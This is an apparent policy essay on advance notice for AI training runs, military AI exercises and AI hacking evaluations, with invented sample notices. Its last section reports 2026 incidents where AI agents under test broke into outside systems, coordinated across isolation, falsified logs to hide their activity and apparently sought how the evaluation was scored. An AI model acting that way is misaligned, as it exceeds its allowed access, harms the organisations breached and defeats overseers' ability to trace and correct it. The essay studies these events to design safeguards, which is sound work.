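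Notice would also give governments time. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know about AI progress before developers build catastrophically dangerous systems, and even before they build systems that can automate AI research. It recommends that governments require their own developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and track progress abroad themselves. It concedes that the available tests often miss important abilities, so officials would struggle to judge the danger from a report. A training notice would contain even less information about capability, so it would mainly prompt governments to ask questions and strengthen defences.

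Leaders of AI companies gave the third argument, about future pacing agreements, much more attention in 2026. At the World Economic Forum that January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Amodei published an essay in September calling for slower progress so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

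Neither document, as Fudenberg and Koh summarise it, proposes that governments notify each other of training runs. The news agency ANI lists three steps in Amodei's essay: outside evaluators inside companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Global cooperation could include advance notice, but calling for it is much less specific than proposing a duty to notify, with a threshold and a deadline.

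The evaluators could serve some of the same purpose. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside organisation able to see a company's unreleased models would shorten or remove the hidden period L. Rivals would learn more from an evaluation than from the size of a run, because the evaluator sees what the model can do. But an American evaluator's findings would reassure Beijing only if Beijing received them and trusted the evaluator.

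### Why a leader might keep quiet

In the second table above, where e is 1, the leader's payoff equals its safety level. When the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3, the leader's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.2 if both sides learn them, because the leader must cut safety to hold off its rival. When they are 1.4 and 0.2, it rises from 0.7 to 1, because the weaker side gives up. A leader therefore has reason to reveal a large lead and hide a small one. A notice about a small lead is also the most likely to speed up the race.

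A follower may not give up as readily as the model assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioural experiment in which participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The result may not carry over to governments, which have advisers and months to think, but it suggests that telling a rival it is behind could be risky even when the gap is large.

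The effect of a notice also depends on how hostile the states are to each other. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding when to use a risky technology. In its model, a weak or moderately hostile follower waits until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this line of research, a wider gap between leader and follower lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. On that view, a notice revealing a large American lead would be safer to send to Britain than to China.

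The leader might agree to give notice if it got something in return. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. That would require far more of both sides than a launch notice does. A plain exchange of notices may still appeal to a leader that fears its lead is shrinking, since it would soon want the same warning from the other side.

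### Could a notice invite sabotage?

A missile flies for about half an hour, so a rival that learns of a test has little chance to stop it in flight. A training run can last five months, and notice at the start gives a rival all that time to interfere.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could deter states from seeking a decisive lead in AI. If one state tried, its rivals would disable the project, perhaps by hacking it and in the worst case by attacking data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

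The threat can deter only if rivals can see a project in time. Advance notice would help with that, and might also spare ordinary runs from attack by showing that they are ordinary. But it would also show rivals what to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that there is no major risk of war because American secrecy would keep China from knowing what the United States was building. If so, advance notice would remove this unplanned protection.

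A rival warned of an AI breakthrough may respond with threats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a hypothetical scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, at a time when the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will be used to develop far more powerful AI, and threatens war unless American development slows. To avoid a conflict that might turn nuclear, the two governments agree to let China verify the slowdown, with little American monitoring of China in return.

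Critics doubt that threats to strike data centres would create stable deterrence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that such strikes blur the line between economic pressure and armed conflict, and that governments could consider them once they treat advanced AI as decisive. It also argues that mistrust prevents credible verification, while mutual hacking makes the system more fragile. Deciding what would justify an attack is also a problem, because the start of a training run doesn't show whether the model will be dangerous. A threshold meant for notices could become an informal trigger for sabotage. An agreement could state that announcing a run gives nobody a right to interfere with it, but a government frightened enough to bomb a data centre would probably ignore that.

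### When would a rival believe a notice?

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender suffers political, reputational or financial losses if it breaks its word. CSET describes four ways to make a signal costly, and the last column of the table below applies them to training notices.

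| Source of the cost | Examples from CSET | Possible use with a training notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: a public commitment that is embarrassing to break | Promises to test AI models | A public promise to announce every run above a threshold |
| Sunk costs: a price paid at the start | Registration rules and testing facilities | A reporting law and a staffed office before the first notice |
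| Instalment costs: a price paid later | Continuing verification and tools that account for chip use | Monitors check chip records throughout the run |
| Reducible costs: a price paid at the start that later conduct can offset | Investment in AI models that people can interpret | A deposit that the sender recovers if the run matches the notice |

A launch notice takes almost no effort to send, but observers can soon check it against the missile's track, and the sender has little to gain by lying. A notice of an AI training run can't be checked that quickly, and the sender might gain a good deal by understating the run or not reporting it.

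Suppose concealing a run is worth G to a government, the chance that its rival discovers the run is p, and discovery brings a penalty F. Honesty pays if:

p × F > G

If G is 10 and the chance of discovery is 50%, the penalty must be above 20. If the chance is only 10%, the penalty must be above 100. Better detection and heavier penalties can therefore partly replace each other, but deterring a small hidden run may require a penalty that no government would carry out.

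A government might also exaggerate, as Khrushchev did. It could announce an enormous run that it didn't have the chips for, to discourage its rival or strengthen its position in talks. The rival might speed up instead. Requiring reports when each run ends would not by itself expose the bluff, since the government could invent those too.

The 1988 agreement sets no penalty for failing to announce a missile launch, but launching without notice is risky because the other side's crews may mistake the missile for an attack. A government that leaves out an AI training run faces no similar risk unless its rival finds out. The European Commission can fine a company that fails to report, but no regulator can fine the US or Chinese government. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when danger is in the middle range, firms keep pacing because if one cheats, the other starts racing and never stops. The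 cheat is punished only after it has gained its lead, and the race exposes both firms to the disaster they were trying to avoid.

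## Could armed forces announce AI exercises and deployments?

Military exercises are more like missile tests than AI training runs are, because rivals can watch the ships, aircraft and vehicles involved, while a government can keep a training run largely hidden. Governments have announced large exercises to their rivals since the 1970s, under agreements written for bombers, troops and tanks. To extend these agreements to AI, negotiators would have to work out which military uses of AI outsiders can see, and whether announcing the others would help anyone.

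### Notices of bombers and troops

In September 1989, sixteen months after the launch agreement, the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed a similar one on exercises. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* requires each country to tell the other, at least 14 days ahead, when it will start one major strategic forces exercise involving heavy bombers each year. The notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

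The agreement doesn't require the sender to state an exercise's location, size or purpose. A country that holds three such exercises in a year has to announce only one, and can choose which. Notice is still useful because many bombers taking off together could look like the start of an attack. Alberque and colleagues report that the agreement remains in force and that the two governments have regularly used it to announce significant exercises. Like the launch agreement, it began as part of the START negotiations and doesn't depend on any treaty that limits weapons.

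The Vienna Document covers ordinary land and air forces across Europe and is politically binding on the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It grew out of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which required early notice of exercises with 25,000 or more personnel, according to the OSCE. In the Soviet Union, the Helsinki rule applied only within 250 kilometres of the country's European borders. Later talks extended the area to the Ural Mountains, and states adopted the first Vienna Document in 1990.

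The current edition, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011), requires governments to give at least 42 days' notice of land exercises that reach thresholds such as 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks. Snap exercises, which commanders order without warning their own troops, are an exception, and a government can announce one when it begins. This lets armies test their readiness, but neighbours find a sudden mobilisation among the hardest exercises to tell from preparations for war.

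Russia suspended implementation of the Vienna Document in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and withdrew from it permanently that March, after invading Ukraine, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Most other members still apply it, though Armenia and Azerbaijan do so only to a limited extent. Graef (2025) recommends using the OSCE to reassess the notice and observation requirements for exercises. A revision could add thresholds for drones, but Russia has blocked the regular updates since 2016.

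The bilateral exercise agreement has outlasted Russian participation in the much broader European one. The main reason may be the forces each agreement covers rather than the difference in breadth. The Vienna Document would have required Russia to be open about the land forces it was using against another member, while the 1989 agreement concerns nuclear forces that Russia was not using in the war.

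India and Pakistan signed their own agreement to give advance notice of exercises and troop movements in April 1991, according to Alberque and colleagues. Four years earlier, an Indian exercise called Brasstacks had put more than 500,000 troops in the field and caused a crisis, and large troop manoeuvres raised tensions again in 1990.

The United States and China have a looser arrangement between their defence ministries. The *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014) describes it as a "voluntary foundation" for notices. One annex encourages briefings on major policy documents, and another encourages each side to invite observers to its exercises. The host decides which exercises to open and should send invitations at least eight weeks ahead. Either side can end the arrangement immediately by writing to the other.

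Both sides can add annexes, as they did in 2015 with one on military crisis notification, so they could add one on uncrewed vehicles without negotiating a new agreement. But China might not use it. Alberque and colleagues report that China has refused to apply a companion memorandum, on encounters between ships and aircraft, in parts of the South China Sea that it claims. Those waters are among the places where notice about drones would be most useful.

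Contacts between the American and Chinese armed forces have continued to stop and start. In November 2025 the two countries' defence chiefs agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, according to the Indo-Pacific Defense Forum's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to ‘deconflict and de-escalate’* (2025). Officers could send notices through such channels, but having a channel doesn't oblige them to.

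### What proposals for military AI ask for

Most of these proposals concern testing, incidents or rules of behaviour, and few include advance notice. The closest to an advance-notice proposal is in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. The paper lists confidence-building measures as ideas for study and doesn't advocate any in particular.

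One proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. States would agree how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near other countries' forces. They could also share information about potential deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. CNAS separately suggests direct talks between armed forces, in which one side could explain how its autonomous vehicle was likely to behave and the other could ask questions. Neither proposal sets a deadline or lists what a notice must contain.

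States could also mark vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, or promise that a human will control every decision to launch nuclear weapons. They could be more open about how they test military AI, but CNAS points out that a rival that learns to test its systems better will have more effective weapons as well as fewer accidents.

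*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2023 workshop run by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. The main measures the participants chose were crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels showing where content came from, joint testing and table-top exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. Advance notice was not among them. The participants were considering general-purpose models, which companies develop and armed forces may adopt. The proceedings note that United Nations talks on certain conventional weapons leave out many such models because they are not obviously weapons.

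In *Time to Act*, Wallin and Reddie (2023) propose shared testing standards and a way to report malfunctions. They argue that a state can discuss how it checks a system without revealing how it built one, because the same checks work on many different systems. An advance notice can't withhold sensitive details in the same way, because its purpose is to tell a rival that a particular force will be in a particular place.

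In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, a 2024 article on the website Lawfare, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues proposed a data exchange modelled partly on Cold War ones. States would share results from evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The exchange could start among countries that had signed an American declaration on responsible military AI.

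Disclosing a system's faults could serve some of the same purposes as announcing an exercise or deployment. The article argues that a rival is more likely to believe a state that blames an incident on a fault if the state disclosed that fault beforehand. Suppose an air force has reported that its drones sometimes lose their position near strong radio interference. If one later crosses a border, the air force's claim of a malfunction will be more believable than if it had first mentioned the fault after the incident. But a rival that knows about the fault could also cause it on purpose, so an armed force would probably want to repair the worst faults before disclosing them.

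The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's staged plan calls for advance notice of major deployments but leaves the thresholds open. Those thresholds would matter a great deal for armed forces, because a small program on a patrol boat may be more likely to start a fight than a large model that drafts supply orders.

In a 2020 article cited by CNAS, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese armed forces, called for US-Chinese measures on military AI and drew on the 1972 naval agreement as a model. But according to Alberque and colleagues, Chinese negotiators had earlier resisted basing rules at sea on that agreement because they thought it implied that China and the United States were adversaries.

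### Which uses could a government announce?

An exercise with a swarm of drones is the easiest to announce. It has a place, a start date and vehicles that other countries can see on radar or from a ship. A notice would help observers interpret what they were going to see anyway.

Advance notice would also deal with a problem that missiles don't raise. A crew watching an uncrewed boat turn toward its ship wants to know whether the move is part of a test, as with a missile launch, but also whether anyone ordered it. CNAS warns that autonomous systems follow their programming even when it no longer suits the situation, and that commanders can't recall them if the radio link fails. The other side may therefore be unable to tell a deliberate signal from an unplanned reaction.

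Software that helps officers make decisions is much harder to announce usefully. Suppose a navy holds its usual autumn exercise, but this year an AI tool recommends where each ship should go. To a foreign crew, the ships would appear to move much as before. If a notice mentioned the tool, the crew could not match that information to anything it observed, and the notice might start a rumour that computers were commanding the fleet.

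The danger from such a tool depends on how much officers rely on it, especially for early warning. CNAS describes automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Notice of an exercise can't show whether officers question the tool's advice. The policy briefings in the 2014 US-Chinese memorandum suit this case better, because one defence ministry could explain to the other which decisions its officers must make themselves.

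Software updates cause a different difficulty. A tank stays roughly the same for years, but engineers can change the software on a hundred drones overnight. The drones look the same the next morning, even if they now follow foreign ships at 200 metres instead of 2,000. A notice that described only the vehicles would then be out of date without any visible sign.

A practical rule would require a new notice only if an update to a drone changes what others may encounter, such as where it goes, how closely it approaches or when it may fire. Announcing every update would not work, because an armed force that updates its drones every two weeks would send 26 notices a year for each type, mostly about small repairs. The sender could still misjudge which updates need a notice, because even its own engineers may not foresee how a change will affect a drone's behaviour at sea.

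### Two invented notices

Suppose the United States and China add an annex on uncrewed vehicles to their 2014 memorandum. In the first notice below, the US Navy announces an exercise. In the second, China announces that it will put armed patrol boats into service around an outpost in the South China Sea. The events, rules and entries are invented, except for the notice periods, which come from the 1989 agreement and the Vienna Document.

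| Entry | American exercise with naval drones | Chinese fielding of armed drone boats |
|---|---|---|
| Time sent | 28 May 2027, at least 14 days ahead | 21 July 2027, at least 42 days ahead |
| Dates | 14 to 18 June 2027 | From 1 September 2027, with no end date |
| Area | Circle with a radius of 150 kilometres in the Philippine Sea | Waters within 40 kilometres of a named outpost |
| Vehicles | 30 to 50 uncrewed boats and aircraft | Up to 12 uncrewed patrol boats |
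| Behaviour without direct control | Steering, changing formation and following American ships | Patrolling, following vessels that approach, and firing back if fired on |
| Limits | No live weapons; no vehicle leaves the area | No boat fires first or leaves the area |
| If the radio link fails | The vehicle stops or circles until a ship collects it | The boat returns to the outpost but can still fire back |
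| Identification | Amber light and a radio signal | Amber light and a radio signal |
| Contact | Duty officer, by radio and telephone | Duty officer, by radio and telephone |
| Changes | New notice for new dates or a larger area; message when ships have collected every vehicle | New notice 42 days before a change in area, behaviour or limits; message at once for an urgent repair |

The first notice covers about 70,700 square kilometres, roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland. A Chinese captain can avoid the area or enter it knowing what to expect. If he enters and a drone boat ten kilometres away turns toward his ship at 40 knots (74 kilometres an hour), it will reach him in about eight minutes. Without the notice, he would have to consider that he might be under attack. Because he has read it, he knows that the boats steer themselves and are not supposed to carry live weapons, and he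 has a number to call.

The notice also helps if something goes wrong. If a boat turns up 30 kilometres outside the circle, the captain knows this was not part of the announced plan. A fault is a reasonable first guess, and the duty officer can tell him whether the boat has lost its link. The notice can't rule out an attack disguised as an exercise, so the captain would be unwise to let the boat come alongside.

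China would gain intelligence as well. It could send a ship to record the swarm's movements for five days, or steer a fishing boat into the swarm's path to see how the drones react. Foreign observers also collect data from missile tests, but they can't get more by provoking a reaction from the missile. The US Navy might respond by using simpler software in announced exercises and practising its best tactics in private. The notices would then still help prevent accidents, but the drones' behaviour in those exercises would be a poor guide to how they fight.

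The second notice would change the orders American commanders give before ships pass near the outpost. They could tell crews to expect a small boat to follow them, and not to treat this alone as preparation for an attack. They could also forbid warning shots near the boats, because a shot might set off return fire that no Chinese officer had ordered. If a boat fired first, it would break its stated limits, and Washington would have a specific reason to demand an explanation.

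CNAS discusses a similar declaration, in which a country tells others that its autonomous ship will fire back if they shoot at it. If every country adopted this rule and no system fired first, the result could be stable. Stability would depend heavily on what counts as being fired on. A warning shot, a flare or a stray round from a nearby fight might each qualify, and if both sides had such ships, one mistake could start an exchange of fire. The notice in the table should therefore define "fired on", even though the definition would show an opponent how far it could go without triggering return fire.

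The entry on lost links is another risk for China, because the US Navy would learn from it that jamming the radio sends the boats home. Beijing might therefore leave it out. But then an American crew that saw a boat abandon its patrol and speed off in a new direction would not know why.

American crews could check some of this notice by watching whether the boats stay inside the area and how closely they follow other ships. They couldn't safely test whether a boat fires only in response, because they would have to shoot at it. Months without an incident would be mildly reassuring, but an update could change the rule the next day.

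The notice could also cause a diplomatic problem. If China announces armed patrols in disputed waters and the United States files the message without objecting, Beijing might later present the lack of objection as acceptance of its claim. CNAS raises the same concern about agreements to close areas to autonomous systems. The annex could state that no notice affects either side's legal position, though governments might still argue about the map.

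The two governments might also disagree about whether a human controls when the boat fires. Beijing could argue that an officer controls this by setting the boat's rules in advance. Washington might answer that a human should approve each shot. A notice would reveal this disagreement before an incident, which would help crews at sea but give a government a reason to announce less.

### Does it matter that "AI exercise" has no fixed meaning?

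Armed forces use AI to sort photographs, plan repairs, steer drones and recommend targets. An agreement that required notice of every exercise using AI could soon cover almost all exercises. A government that wanted to avoid the duty could call the same software automation. Using the word "autonomous" instead of "AI" would help only a little. In their 2024 article, Shoker and colleagues describe autonomy as a spectrum without an agreed definition, and suggest that states discuss the definition early in their talks.

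Negotiators could avoid much of this by basing the duty to notify on how vehicles behave. A rule might require notice whenever uncrewed vehicles operate without direct control in a stated area, whether they run a neural network or older rule-based software. CNAS makes a related point about rules for autonomous systems, noting that other countries can see what a vehicle does even though they can't inspect its code.

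Observers can still only partly tell whether a vehicle is operating "without direct control", because a boat that steers itself can look just like one that a sailor steers from a ship. Radio traffic gives some evidence, since remote control needs a working link, but vehicles that steer themselves might also send data home. A simpler rule would require notice based on the number of vehicles, much as the Vienna Document does with troops and tanks. The table compares the three approaches, with an invented threshold of 20 vehicles.

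| Activity | Any use of AI | Uncrewed vehicles without direct control | At least 20 uncrewed vehicles at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers plan an ordinary exercise with an AI tool | Notice | No notice | No notice |
| Sailors steer 40 drone boats, one each | Depends on the software | No notice | Notice |
| 40 drone boats steer themselves | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| 30 target drones fly a preset route | Unclear | Notice | Notice |
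| One armed boat patrols by itself | Probably notice | Notice | No notice |
| Could a rival check? | Hardly | Partly | Mostly, by counting |

A rule based on the number of vehicles would cover some harmless exercises, such as the one with 40 remote-controlled boats, but an extra notice takes little work. It would also miss the single armed boat, which is more serious because one boat is enough to start an incident. An agreement could combine the last two rules by requiring notice of any exercise with at least 20 uncrewed vehicles and of any armed vehicle that operates outside its own country's undisputed waters or airspace without direct control.

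A navy could still split a swarm of 38 boats into two exercises of 19. The agreement could prevent the simplest version of this by adding together all the vehicles that one country operates within, say, 200 kilometres of each other in the same week. Snap exercises would also need their own rule. If an admiral launches 40 drone boats without warning the fleet, other countries can expect notice no earlier than the moment of launch, but that notice could still reach a nearby captain before the first boat does.

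## Would advance notice help when an AI test reaches another country's systems?

When an AI model under test breaks into a computer abroad, the computer's defenders can't tell whether anyone intended the intrusion, just as a crew watching an unexpected missile can't tell whether anyone intended the launch. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems several times in 2026, and one victim was a foreign government. The developers had not planned any of these intrusions, so they could have announced the tests in advance but not which systems the models would break into.

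### The intrusions of 2026

The largest known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of hacking ability. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

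METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, Reuters reported, according to VOA.

The victim knew about the attack before OpenAI discovered, a week after it ended, that its own models were responsible. Rowe (2026) reported on 22 July, in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*, that OpenAI expected such attacks "to become more commonplace with the proliferation of increasingly cyber-capable models".

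On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The evaluations went back to April, and malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. If an organisation breached in April first learned of it from the public disclosure, it would have waited three to four months, though Anthropic may have told it sooner.

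In another case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health data. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into several websites, including this one, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Neither AFP nor VOA reports when the breach happened, how long Australia waited to hear about it, or whether OpenAI was evaluating the agent, training it or using it for ordinary work. The last detail matters because a duty to give notice only of evaluations would not cover an agent that strayed during training.

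### What a notice could have contained

Security testers already give a kind of advance notice. When a company hires them to break into its network, the two sides first agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, on which dates and from which internet addresses. They also exchange telephone numbers so either side can stop the test.

The company often tells only a few managers about the test, so that it can see how its defenders react. If the defenders catch an intruder, a manager calls the testers and asks whether it is them. If it isn't, the company knows within minutes that the attack is real.

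An AI developer can copy the dates, addresses and telephone number, but it can't get the owner's consent if the evaluation is supposed to stay on its own machines, because there is no outside owner to ask. The developer also can't send a useful notice to every hospital and power company in the world. It could more sensibly tell its own government, which would pass the notice to a foreign government's cyber-security centre. A victim that found an intruder would contact the centre, which would check its list of tests.

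The invented notice below shows what Washington might send to Beijing under such an arrangement.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Time sent | 3 May 2027, 09:00 UTC |
| Test window | 4 May, 12:00 UTC, to 6 May, 12:00 UTC |
| Activity | Evaluation of a model's hacking ability, with about 500 agents |
| Intended reach | The developer's own computers only |
| Identifying marks | Internet addresses of the test site |
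| Contact | Duty engineer who can stop every agent within five minutes, at any hour |
| Permission | None; anyone affected may block and remove the agents |
| Afterwards | Message when the test ends; incident report if an agent reaches an outside system |

Suppose a Chinese power company finds an intruder at 03:00 UTC on 5 May and alerts the national centre. The centre sees that an American test is under way and that the intruder's address matches one in the notice. It rings the duty engineer, who stops all 500 agents and starts checking where else they went. Without the notice, the centre would know only that someone was attacking the company from an American data centre.

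The identifying marks are the least dependable part of the notice. An agent that falsifies logs might also remove its label, so the marks have to be outside its control. Internet addresses are better, but an intruder can pass through somebody else's computer, and the victim would then see that computer's address. The developer also may not know which route an agent would take out of a supposedly sealed test site, since it would have closed any route it knew about. A matching address is therefore good evidence of a stray test, but a different address doesn't rule one out, so the duty engineer would need a record of everything leaving the site, stored where the agents couldn't alter it.

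Advance notice might have saved several days in tracing the Hugging Face attack. If American developers had registered their test windows with a government office, Hugging Face could have asked by 16 July which companies had been testing hacking ability that week. OpenAI could then have begun searching its records at least four days before it connected the attack to its own tests. The notice would have shortened the attack only if Hugging Face had spotted the agents before 13 July and OpenAI had quickly confirmed that they were its own.

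The benefit of advance notice to the organisations that Anthropic's models breached depends on whether they had noticed anything. A list of test windows helps a system's owner who has found an intruder and wants to know who is responsible. Owners need an incident report if they haven't found the intruder, or if the notice has expired by the time the damage is discovered.

A telephone number to call would have helped Australia too, but a notice would have done less there to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to interpret the breach as the start of a war. The same intrusion into a Chinese ministry would have been harder to explain.

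Preparing a notice might also lead the developer to take precautions before the test. The developer has to appoint someone with the authority to stop the agents, and make sure that person is awake during the test, to fill in the contact entry. Somebody also has to check where the agents can go to fill in the intended reach. These precautions would help even if no foreign official read the notice, though a developer could take them without sending one.

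### What the United States and China agreed

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a system for telling China about AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The system might warn of rogue AI anywhere in the world, and of actions by an autonomous system that the other side could mistake for an attack (Tom's Hardware, *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*). These warnings would be incident reports rather than advance notices of tests.

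Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records an agreement to set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". According to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House used almost the same words but replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", the term Donald Trump prefers. The next exchange is due in November according to China's list, or "by November" according to the American one.

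Both governments described the dialogue as a place to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither announcement defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or required notice of a test. China's list also says the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, but that item doesn't mention tests either.

Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested later talks could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

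In November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two governments were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). "Before their release" refers to when developers test their models, so the statement does not promise the other government advance notice of those tests.

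Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, but it gave the Chinese account that they had promised an action plan for a stable relationship and more cooperation on AI. Xi urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

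Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not describe them or give a date for negotiating them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the end of the month, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that the two governments had also not explained how their unwritten understanding on human control of military AI would work.

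Nothing the two governments announced between September and November requires either of them to give notice before an evaluation, a training run or a release. They agreed to set up a way to talk about incidents and to keep discussing the rest.

### Which incidents the channel would carry

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission would be a likely trigger for a message. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach of a Chinese government portal like the Australian one would require a message under Triolo's rule but might not under Chan's, because an agent can read records without shutting anything down.

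Chan's threshold would keep trivial reports out of the channel, but it would be hard to apply in the first hour, when nobody knows how much harm an intruder will do. Triolo's threshold suits a worried defender better, but it would produce many more messages. Both governments would also first need domestic rules that make developers report, which the United States largely lacks.

Logogram's undated proposal *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* would keep the channel voluntary and limit it to shared risks such as malfunctions, theft by outsiders and misuse by non-state groups. The two governments would handle clearly hostile state acts outside the channel. That division makes sense once investigators know what happened, but at the start of an intrusion the victim is still trying to find out whether the act is hostile. Officials would therefore have to use the channel before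 they knew whether the incident belonged there. A list of announced tests could help them decide.

Logogram also recommends regular exchanges outside emergencies, to keep the channel working. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, similarly argue that US-Chinese dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Their model is the consultation the two militaries hold on safety at sea. Advance notices would give the people at each end of the channel something to send every month. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers as a model the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which have exchanged routine messages since they opened.

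China and the United States have had trouble with direct lines before. According to Lim and Kok, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom they interviewed, thinks a notification system is easily achievable but questions whether the two governments would use it effectively. Lim and Kok also say the plan leaves out the private sector. Without companies' involvement, an official who answers the telephone might have no way to stop a company's agents.

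### Reassuring a rival during an intrusion

Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would "assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". The Straits Times quotes him as calling a hotline "a step in the right direction".

Washington can use a hotline to tell Beijing that an intrusion was an accident, but a government that had ordered the intrusion would say the same. In the power company example, the advance notice makes the explanation somewhat more believable. Because Washington sent the notice two days earlier, it can't have made up the test as an excuse after China caught the intruder, though it could have planned the excuse along with the attack.

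If the intrusion ends when the duty engineer stops the test, Beijing learns that the Americans control the agents. Stopping the test limits the damage, but it doesn't show that the agents got in by accident, because a government hacker could also stop on request.

The test instructions would be better evidence. Washington could include a cryptographic hash of them in the notice. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Beijing could learn nothing useful from the hash alone. After an incident, Washington would hand over the instructions, and Chinese experts would recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had changed them since the notice. They would still have to trust that the agents had received only these instructions. Washington might also refuse to hand over the instructions if they revealed too much about how the developer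 tests its models.

True explanations can sound implausible too. METR concluded that the agents who attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. If 700 foreign AI agents had entered a Chinese ministry's systems and Washington had given that explanation, a Chinese security official might reasonably not have believed it. The explanation would be easier to accept if a notice filed beforehand had described a hacking evaluation with scored tasks.

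A government may not have time for all of this. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave the other side only minutes to decide whether it was under attack, according to American and Chinese experts in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of the experts, wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a rule against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, another, wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on such systems. Nobody could compare hashes in a few minutes, so a notice would help only if the officer on duty could find it at once and reach someone who could stop the test.

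### Could a notice hide a real attack?

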